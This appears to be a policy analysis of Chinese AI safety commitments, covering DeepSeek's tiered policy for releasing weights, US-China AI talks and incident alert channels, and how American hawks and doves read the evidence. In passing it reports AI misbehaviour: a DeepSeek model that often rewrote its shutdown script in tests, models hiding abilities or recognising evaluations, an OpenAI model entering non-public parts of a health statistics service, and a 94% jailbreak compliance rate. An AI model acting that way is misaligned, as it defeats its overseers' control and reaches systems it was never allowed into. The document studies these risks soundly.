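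The tests took staff and computing time, and the Shanghai laboratory has now run them at least twice. The political consequences seem to have been minor so far. None of the testers has visibly suffered for publishing bad results, and the laboratory's first report hardly embarrassed Chinese companies, since no model from any country was in the red zone. Fangcun took the greater risk by publishing a 39% failure rate for a new and very popular Chinese model without the developer's support.

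The Shanghai laboratory followed up with harder tests and possible remedies, which is fairly strong evidence that its researchers care about these risks. Concordia AI's motives are more mixed, because it helps write the thresholds, advises companies and charges them for testing their models. Even when the fee is fixed, it still has an interest in being hired again. DeepSeek paid for a test it could not veto, which is better evidence of concern than its signing of the industry pledge. But an indifferent company might also have paid for the test to reassure foreign customers about a model it was already replacing.

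Outsiders can check this work better than almost anything else in the Chinese record, because many of the models are open and foreign laboratories can run similar tests and compare the results. But outsiders can't see whether anyone inside DeepSeek or Alibaba reads a bad result and acts on it before the next release.

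## DeepSeek's conditions for releasing model weights

On the evening of 3 December 2026, web users noticed a new 12-page document in the transparency section of DeepSeek's website. It summarised DeepSeek's policy for managing the most serious risks of its models and, for the first time, set out when the company would refuse to release a model's weights. The document had disappeared from the site by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), and DeepSeek does not seem to have explained why. Its contents are fairly clear because users had saved copies and reporters had already described the text in detail, but it is less clear whether the policy still applies.

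Most of the safety promises that Chinese companies have made would require little sacrifice to keep. This one might require more, because DeepSeek owes much of its standing to giving its models away. In an earlier document about how its models work, DeepSeek described itself as "adhering to an open-source approach". Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told a US House committee in 2025 that the speed, openness and quality of DeepSeek's releases challenged the assumption that America would stay ahead in AI. Other Chinese companies have also become more open. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, now publishes the weights of some of its best ones. If DeepSeek held back a model, many developers could download a competitor's instead.

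### What the policy requires

People can use DeepSeek's models through its website or its API, which lets other software send requests to the model, or they can download the weights and run the model themselves. The policy requires separate approval for offering a model on DeepSeek's own service and for releasing its weights. Because the safeguards on that service don't come with the weights, DeepSeek promises to test without those safeguards every model it plans to release openly.

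The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the second question by distinguishing a model that is merely able to deceive people from one that also tends to do so.

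DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models available only through controlled access. It assigns a separate tier for each risk area, because a model with an ordinary overall ranking could still be among the most dangerous in one area.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
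|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Complete the ordinary safety assessments |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the frontier | Analyse the risk against red lines; apply safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; test without service-level safeguards; consider releasing in stages; get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Show that the remaining risk is below the red line by a sufficient margin; record that margin internally; get the ethics committee's approval |

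DeepSeek takes both its red lines and its method of analysing them from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek promises not to go ahead with the release. It could then pause, offer a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek's conditions are closer to what the Seoul commitments ask for than anything the three Chinese signatories are known to have published about their own models. The main omission is a promise to stop development. DeepSeek promises to evaluate models during training as well as before release, but it promises to stop only their release.

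### One model through the tiers

ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and its evaluators score it out of 100 in each area.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 65 | 68 | 80 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 72 | 50 | 70 | L3 |
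| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 55 | 75 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 50 | 65 | L1 |

DeepSeek can't publish only the harmless part of a set of weights, so the model has to meet the L3 conditions for biology even though it is L1 in two other areas. DeepSeek's analysts would assume that anyone could download it. They might ask whether it would help a small group with some laboratory training complete steps they would otherwise fail. If it would, there is no safety margin and DeepSeek has to withhold the weights. It could still offer the model on its website if its filters reliably blocked requests for that kind of help.

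DeepSeek might then try to remove the dangerous knowledge. If the model's biology score fell to 45 on retesting, it would be L1 in that area and would need the committee's approval only because of its manipulation risk.

Suppose DeepSeek shelves the original model instead, and eight months later a competitor publishes an open model that scores 75 or more in every area. The shelved model could still help the same group make the same weapon, but it would now be L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could release it without any red-line analysis.

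### How firm the conditions are

One reasonable argument for letting the bar move is that withholding a model protects few people once a more dangerous one is freely available. DeepSeek's evaluators also have to record how much a model adds to existing risks and to their accumulation, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). But a weaker model may be cheaper to run or easier to modify, and so reach people who could not use the stronger one. A moving bar also ties the level of caution required of DeepSeek to that of the least careful developer in the world.

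The tiers would not have restricted V4 Pro 0813, the model that often rewrote its shutdown script in Concordia AI's tests. It trailed the leading open models in every area, so it would be rated L1 in all of them. The ordinary assessment might detect such behaviour, since it covers what a model is inclined to do. But under the policy, a model's ability determines whether it goes to the ethics committee, so a model of average ability that behaved this way could be released without the committee's approval.

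A model's level also depends on which test is used. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came first on one hacking benchmark but scored well below the best American model on another. It would have been L3 for cyberattacks based on the first result, but no higher than L2 based on the second. DeepSeek's experts would have to decide which benchmark to rely on, knowing that the lower level would make release easier.

The ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. So the committee is mainly internal, and several members would come from teams that benefit from a quick release. DeepSeek requires the people who evaluate a model to be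 independent of those who manage its release, which should make it harder to change an unfavorable result, but the committee could still approve the model despite that result.

The committee may also not be much of a concession, because China's trial rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, already require organisations to set up a committee of at least seven people if their AI research involves ethically sensitive areas. The rules also call for some members from outside the organisation, which is more than DeepSeek seems to promise in its summary.

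Recording the safety margin internally is a real weakness, but DeepSeek did promise to publish some information in each model card. The card must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including any from outside evaluators) and give the reasons for the decision. Readers would therefore learn that DeepSeek thought the margin was sufficient, and roughly why, but perhaps not how large it was, since a company could describe a wide margin and a very thin one in the same reassuring terms.

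None of the detailed press accounts mentions a penalty for breaking the policy. DeepSeek calls it an internal framework, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), and the company's own committee reviews major changes to it. Public pressure could in theory replace a formal penalty, as in Fearon's account of tied hands. But 观察者网 reports that many developers reacted to the policy by worrying that DeepSeek would stop releasing open models. These users are more likely to punish DeepSeek for withholding weights to comply with the policy than for releasing them in violation of it.

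### Why DeepSeek may have written it

European law probably explains much of the wording of DeepSeek's policy. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a term DeepSeek uses in the policy's title. The European Commission (2025) describes the safety chapter of its code of practice as a way for companies to comply with those duties. The code lists four risks that companies must always assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek lists the same four but leaves out radiological and nuclear risks.

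The two documents have similar wording as well as similar headings. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek then lists behaviours such as self-replication, deception and seeking power. The European code has nearly the same definition and the same list in the same order, including the odd term "self-reasoning". DeepSeek's drafters must have worked from the code or from something based on it. The definition is therefore weak evidence of what DeepSeek itself fears, although it does rule out the political meaning of *anquan*.

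Investors may also have influenced DeepSeek's release conditions. Yicai, the business news service 刘 writes for, reported in November that 31 investors had emerged in a large DeepSeek financing round and that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had kept control. Investors in a round that large usually want to know how a company manages legal and political risks.

Chinese officials may have privately asked for conditions like these. TC260's September framework had criticised open models, and 观察者网 notes that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models. The three companies may have acted at about the same time because a regulator had spoken to all of them, or because they had all drawn the same lesson from models like GLM-5.3.

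Appealing to foreign customers is a weaker explanation for the policy. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned the app on government devices. They were concerned about how DeepSeek handled data. A policy about biological weapons and self-replication does little to address that, though it might still impress a bank choosing between Chinese models.

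A promise made for these reasons can still bind the company. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models that break its rules. If European officials treated the policy as DeepSeek's account of how it complies, ignoring it could become costly whether or not anyone at DeepSeek worries about catastrophe. But this pressure applies only to the parts of the policy that someone outside the company can check and cares about. A European official might notice a missing evaluation, but would find it much harder to tell that the committee had judged a margin too generously.

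### After a long silence

DeepSeek had previously said very little about catastrophic risks. It was not among the signatories of the Seoul commitments or the scientists' early statements, and the domestic pledge it did sign required much less.

Against that record, a commissioned risk assessment and a 12-page policy within about a week are a marked change. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have promoted the policy much. 新浪财经's *DeepSeek发布开源AI风险管控文件* (2026) describes web users finding it on the site. A company that mainly wanted publicity would probably have promoted it more, and would not have taken it down a day later. But a change in DeepSeek's legal and financial position could explain the policy just as well as a change of mind.

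Withholding a model would be stronger evidence, unless DeepSeek also stood to profit from doing so. DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence, so other companies can run its models and sell access to them. If it withheld the weights of its best model and offered the model only through its own service, those companies could not sell access to that model. DeepSeek might then earn more, which its new investors might welcome, and it could cite a safety policy to justify a decision made for commercial reasons.

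DeepSeek would be most convincing if it gave up money as well as prestige. For example, it might delay both the weights and the hosted service of what would have been the world's strongest open model, publish the test the model failed, and release the weights only after fixing the problem. A delay of several months would be much harder to dismiss than Zhipu's two weeks. Delaying only the weights would still be informative if DeepSeek later released them, since a company that wanted to close its models for profit would have little reason to open them again.

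### The four questions for DeepSeek

DeepSeek can bind itself to a release policy, and because Liang controls the company, he can probably decide alone whether it keeps that policy. The Chinese state could overrule him whether he chose to keep it or drop it.

So far the policy has taken staff time and caused some alarm among developers, but DeepSeek is not known to have delayed or withheld any model because of it. If its next models also trail the leading open ones in every risk area, they will be L1 and the strict conditions will not restrict their release.

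A company unconcerned about catastrophe might well have written most of this to prepare for European regulators or to leave itself free to withhold the weights of its best models. It would have had less reason to promise to test models without their safeguards, because those tests will often make a model look worse than the hosted version most customers use, and the model card has to summarise the results.

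Outsiders can check the next model card for the promised statement, and can run their own tests on any weights DeepSeek releases to see whether the tier was plausible. They can't see the committee's discussions or, unless DeepSeek publishes it, the analysis behind a safety margin. They can most easily check whether DeepSeek puts the policy back on its website and whether the L3 condition is still in it.

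## Official talks between the United States and China

A developer like DeepSeek can hold back its own model, but only the American and Chinese governments can make promises about slowing the race between their countries. The two governments held official talks on AI once in 2024 and began again in 2026. Both sides were signalling, and an American promise can be cheap talk just as a Chinese one can.

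### Geneva and the nuclear statement

At a summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration.

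Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025. Neither seems to have explained why, but some likely reasons are fairly obvious. Washington wanted to discuss technical risks, while Beijing also wanted to discuss export controls. Yang specialized in America rather than AI, so the talks could not become very technical. And by the summer of 2024, Chinese officials had little reason to bargain with an administration that might be gone in a few months.

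On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American arms control official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China gave up little by agreeing, since no government has shown any wish to let a machine make that decision. Still, the statement is about a specific decision, which makes it more precise than most of what Chinese leaders have said about AI.

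Outsiders can't verify the promise, because launch procedures are secret. The promise also doesn't cover anything that happens before the decision to launch. If an AI system gave a false alarm of incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision.

### From Beijing to New York

The talks resumed under Donald Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between governments.

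The White House did not formally announce the dialogue at the time. Trump's comments suggested that the leaders had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The US trade representative said they had not discussed controls on chip exports. China was therefore keener to publicise the dialogue, perhaps because it gained more from being seen as America's equal in AI.

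Quartz (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, said in July that China wanted technical rather than political talks and expected to spend about a month deciding which ministries to send. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Such interpretations make it awkward for either country to propose cooperation, since the other may see the offer as a sign of weakness and press harder.

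Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Less than two weeks earlier, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. American security agencies had also just accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

At the meeting, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how this would work. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Five days later, the presidents had agreed to it.

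### The White House and Chinese accounts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the summit ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The two governments then announced what they had agreed, each in its own words. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version in a few sentences, and ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) summarises the American one.

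| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | November | November |
| Incidents | A communication channel | A communication channel |
| Terminology | The leaders chose "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence" | Keeps the term "AI" |
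| Specific work | Bessent expected to discuss tests before release and human authority over important decisions | Public summary lists neither |

The American and Chinese accounts agree on the two main results, so there is little doubt that both governments made these promises. The American account also includes specific topics of work that the Chinese account does not. China may have accepted those topics in private, but Bessent's description is weak evidence that it did.

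The disagreement over terminology could cause misunderstandings between the two governments. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving "SI models". An American official could take this to cover any accident with an advanced chatbot, and a Chinese official could reasonably reply that no superintelligent model exists yet.

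The presidents also described their aims differently. On the morning of their 24 September talks, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that the US Department of Justice was America's guardrail. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI development is "always under human control". Roytburg saw a gap between Trump's public posture and his Treasury secretary's diplomacy.

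Trump's claim about China is partly right. Xi did not propose limiting training or banning any kind of model, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown as fearmongering that same month. A leader who believes people already control AI can promise to keep it under human control without changing anything.

Trump was wrong about international rules, however. He had told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing it. The ministry repeated this on 28 September when a reporter asked whether talks with America would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's position still differs from Trump's, even though China risks little by praising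 the UN, since a body in which every major power must agree is unlikely to restrain Chinese companies soon.

### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides planned to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. A week later the November round still had no separate date. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

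Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xi again called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Trump again opposed global regulation, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements and needed careful management. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but neither government seems to have published a list of them.

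Bessent reported a more definite result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent's claim that the leaders had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This would be much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. A swarm of drones that chooses its own targets might count as a major action or as a minor part of one, and Bessent didn't explain what a human would have to do to be "involved".

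The dialogue round due in November does not appear to have taken place as a separate meeting. Officials may have discussed AI on the sidelines of the Shenzhen summit, but neither government has published a list of participants, and there is no public sign that they settled the channel's thresholds, staffing or duties. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had hoped the round would produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents, and thought both were feasible. By early December, the two governments had announced both in principle without detailing either.

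### Reporting one's own accident

A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a communication channel. It gives up more if it uses the channel to report its own accident, because it admits a failure to its main rival and may reveal what its best models can do. Willingness to report an accident would therefore be a better signal than agreeing to the channel.

OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company reported no evidence that anyone's personal records had been accessed. If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, OpenAI would have been the first to know, and American officials could have warned Beijing only after the company told them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China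 explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), identified private-sector involvement as a missing part of the proposed alert system.

Suppose Washington does find out about the accident. To use invented numbers, admitting it would do the United States 5 units of harm, and a Chinese government that mistook it for an attack would do 100. If Washington keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that China will notice the accident and mistake it for an attack, so the expected harm is 20. If calling Beijing with a warning lowers that chance to 5%, the expected harm is 5 from the remaining danger plus 5 from the embarrassment, or 10 in total, so Washington should call.

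If the model instead left so few traces that the chance of a misreading was only 4% without a warning and 1% with one, the expected loss would be 4 from staying silent and 6 from calling, so Washington would stay silent. The same reasoning applies to Beijing. The two governments would therefore tend to use the channel for accidents that the other side was likely to discover anyway. If a laboratory learned that its model had hidden a dangerous ability during testing, but nothing had crossed a border, neither government would have much reason to call, although the news might be extremely useful to the other country's laboratories.

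This also limits what a call would show about the government making it. Even a government that cared nothing about loss of control would report an accident that might otherwise start a war. Reporting an accident that its rival would never have found would be much stronger evidence that it cares about safety.

The government receiving a call would also have to decide whether to believe it. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to claim that an AI agent had escaped from a test. The caller would want this claim to be believed whether or not it was true, so the message fails Farrell and Rabin's test for self-signalling. Technical evidence, such as the agent's logs, would make the claim more believable but would also reveal more about the model.

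In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points out that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a government might misread even a well-meant warning. A Chinese general told that an agent was loose in Chinese power networks might wonder whether the message was a warning or a threat.

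### Unanswered calls

The United States and China have long had hotlines, but their record is poor. The two countries set up a link between their presidents in 1998. The following year, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. The American ambassador then spent hours trying to reach someone in authority in Beijing. The two countries set up a defence hotline in 2008, but Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Biden's Asia policy, complained in 2021 that it had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

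Part of the reason is that a Chinese official who answers a call in a crisis may have no authority to say anything until the leadership has agreed on a position. Refusing to talk is also a form of protest. Some Chinese strategists suspect that reliable crisis channels encourage the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China.

Direct contact has sometimes worked. In October 2020 and January 2021, the top American general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Li took both calls. But both men had time to prepare, and an AI incident could spread across many networks before anyone had arranged a call.

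Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua security centre that Fu Ying leads, told the *Straits Times* that a notification system does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to accept that they share vulnerabilities. Sun wants each side to name points of contact, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures, which would at least make clear who is responsible for answering.

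Sun's argument is more convincing for some accidents than for others. After the Belgrade bombing, an American explanation was of little practical use to China because the damage was already done. But if an American AI agent were still copying itself through Chinese networks, Chinese engineers would urgently need to know how it worked and how to stop it, so China's leaders would have a strong reason to answer even if they were furious.

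A warning about an accident that had already happened would be more like the 1999 call. Regular test calls between people who know each other would help in both cases. Kelly and colleagues similarly call for a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

### Safety inside the trade talks

The New York dialogue was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, which also covered tariffs and plans for joint trade and investment councils. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue and placed it under the trade mechanism. A Treasury secretary and a vice premier who manages the economy led the dialogue, while the Geneva delegations came mainly from foreign policy and security offices.

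This arrangement makes it easy to sacrifice safety talks for other goals. If Washington tightened its chip controls and Beijing wanted to retaliate, buying fewer soybeans could raise Chinese food costs, but postponing a meeting about model testing would cost Chinese businesses nothing. China did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

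An American negotiator might also offer to drop a demand for safety tests if China bought more farm goods. Even without such a deal, the setting makes each side's signals harder to interpret. Xi wanted looser chip controls when he came to Washington, so his warm words about cooperation might reflect concern about AI, a wish for better chips or both.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Xi still met Trump, which suggests that Beijing valued the wider relationship enough to put up with the new rules. But there is no public record of the separate round of AI talks. There is no evidence that the chip rules are the reason for this, and slow preparation would explain the missing record equally well.

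The trade channel has two advantages. It meets often because both governments want something from it, whereas the Geneva talks were not tied to other negotiations and lapsed. Breaking off the AI dialogue could also endanger tariff cuts that both sides want, which gives the promise some of the backing that stand-alone talks lack. This helps only while the trade talks are going well. The current truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and its extension may depend on the presidents' next meeting, in Miami in mid-December.

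A separate technical group could protect the work from these disputes. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to evaluate loss of control, how to test models that recognise an evaluation, and how to build test environments that models can't escape. Chinese testers have run into some of these problems, so they would have experience to share. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought it was too early for arms control but saw room for common standards and guidelines.

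### The four questions for both governments

Xi can order Chinese companies and ministries to follow an agreement. But Vice Premier He Lifeng runs economic policy and has no known authority over the Chinese military, so he could not settle the military part of any deal. Trump can direct American agencies but may change course, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary over chips. A later president could also abandon the talks, as happened with the talks held under Biden.

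Neither government has risked much so far. Trump took a small political risk by agreeing to a dialogue after rejecting new guardrails, and Xi took one by meeting Trump just after the new chip rules. The two leaders had tariffs and other business to discuss, so they would probably have met without any agreement on AI.

A government indifferent to AI safety might well have made the same promises, because it would still want to avoid an accidental war, look responsible and keep the trade talks going. Chan nevertheless sees value in official talks because they show people in China that the leadership has approved engagement. A Chinese laboratory that wants to compare tests with an American one would find it easier to ask for permission now than before September.

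Outsiders can see when the presidents meet, but they may never learn whether anyone has used the incident channel, since both sides could have good reasons to keep a call secret. They could more easily check whether each government has named the office that will answer calls, published a definition of a reportable incident and confirmed that it has completed a test call. None of these steps would reveal secret information about a model, and neither government appears to have taken any of them by early December.

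## How American hawks and doves read the evidence

Americans who study Chinese AI safety promises mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what it means. Hawks think the promises should not soften American competition with China, while doves think they reflect enough real concern to justify engagement. One person can lean both ways. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but twelve days later he was discussing AI risks with a Chinese vice premier.

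### The hawks' case

Hawks give most weight to what Chinese companies have done. All three that signed the Seoul commitments missed the deadline for a safety framework, and none is known to have faced consequences. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accepts that more Chinese researchers now worry about AI risks, but argues that Chinese laboratories still don't match American safety practice. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation by 2025, and that none had published one for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

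SemiAnalysis adds that Chinese companies rarely publish safety results and that no rule requires them to test for dangerous capabilities.

This is good evidence that Chinese companies have given up little for safety, but weaker evidence that they don't believe in the danger. Some of it is also getting old. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, and Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's safeguards had improved a lot by August 2026, although determined attackers could still get past them. Anthropic competes with these companies and gains if Washington restricts them. That interest doesn't account for the 94% figure, which came from government testers.

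Hawks also point out that safety language can help Beijing argue for looser chip controls, slow an American rival that is ahead, and win over developing countries. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva and later joined Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in the most critical technologies and does not seek coexistence (Chhabra 2025). A government with that aim would praise safety whether or not it was worried about AI's risks.

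China's demands before talks fit this suspicion. In a late August 2026 post, the state broadcaster CCTV asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks any serious discussion would have to start with that distinction. A hawk could answer that Beijing will classify every chip control as technological competition.

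If China talked about safety mainly to slow America down, though, it should have been pleased when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that September for American companies to slow down. Instead, the foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering. This evidence is imperfect because Amodei also wanted to deny China advanced chips, which gave Beijing a separate reason to object. But a government that simply wanted a slower rival could have welcomed the proposed slowdown while objecting to the chip restrictions.

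A third hawkish argument is that the Party can reverse any pledge. No court or electorate can hold Xi Jinping to a promise, and DeepSeek's release policy disappeared from its website within a day. This is a serious objection to relying on Chinese promises, but an American president can drop promises too. The Party's freedom also lets it impose rules as quickly as it abandons them.

Beijing might not use that power for safety. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Controls on weights could keep a dangerous model from spreading, but chip designs would not help a bioterrorist, so the combination looks more like an attempt to keep valuable technology at home.

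### Distillation as evidence of bad faith

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). China replied that Washington was suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

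Hawks treat the accusation as evidence about every Chinese promise. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors. Hawks reason that a company that breaks such terms thousands of times because nobody can stop it would probably also break an unenforceable safety promise.

If the distillation accusations are true, they are a fair reason to doubt a company's word. But distillation is a common technique and isn't itself illegal. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it to the Americans as standard practice. Distillation is also evidence about commercial honesty more than about fear of catastrophe, since a company that copies its rivals may still take safety seriously.

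The accusation also undermines another hawkish claim, that America must not slow down. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If that is right, slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy, so they would slow down too. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors. If they are right, the effect would be smaller.

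Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, sees a related problem. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to rely on American work on alignment and security. That would explain why they spend little on safety, even if they are not indifferent to danger. It is still worrying, because a company has to spend time and money to apply someone else's safety research.

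### The doves' case

Doves can take China's commitments seriously without thinking well of the Communist Party, because its interest in survival is more reliable than goodwill. The Center for American Progress argues that the Party's main interest is staying in power, and that a rogue AI causing chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, similarly expects China to see that limits on advanced AI are in its national interest.

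But fear of uncontrollable AI doesn't necessarily lead to restraint at home. The Center for American Progress itself thinks the Party probably believes its own laboratories are under control and worries most about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. A government with that view would want to know how America manages the danger, and might have little interest in slowing DeepSeek. So this argument is a better reason to hold talks than to expect Chinese companies to change.

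The second argument is that Chinese institutions and tests have grown since 2023. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a Bloomberg column by Catherine Thorbecke (2026), cites Concordia AI's finding that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese regulators, who used to worry mostly about what AI systems might say, now also worry about what AI agents might do.

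The growth in papers is evidence of interest, but AI research overall has also been growing, and academic papers don't delay companies' models. Thorbecke also reports that five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with at least one release in the past year. That is a higher share than the 3 in 13 that Anthropic gave for 2025, but the two counts cover different companies, which may explain some of the apparent rise. Thorbecke's figure is also compatible with SemiAnalysis's much lower one, because Thorbecke counts developers and SemiAnalysis counts releases. If a company releases 20 models and publishes safety results for one, it is included in Thorbecke's five, but 19 of its 20 releases still have no results.

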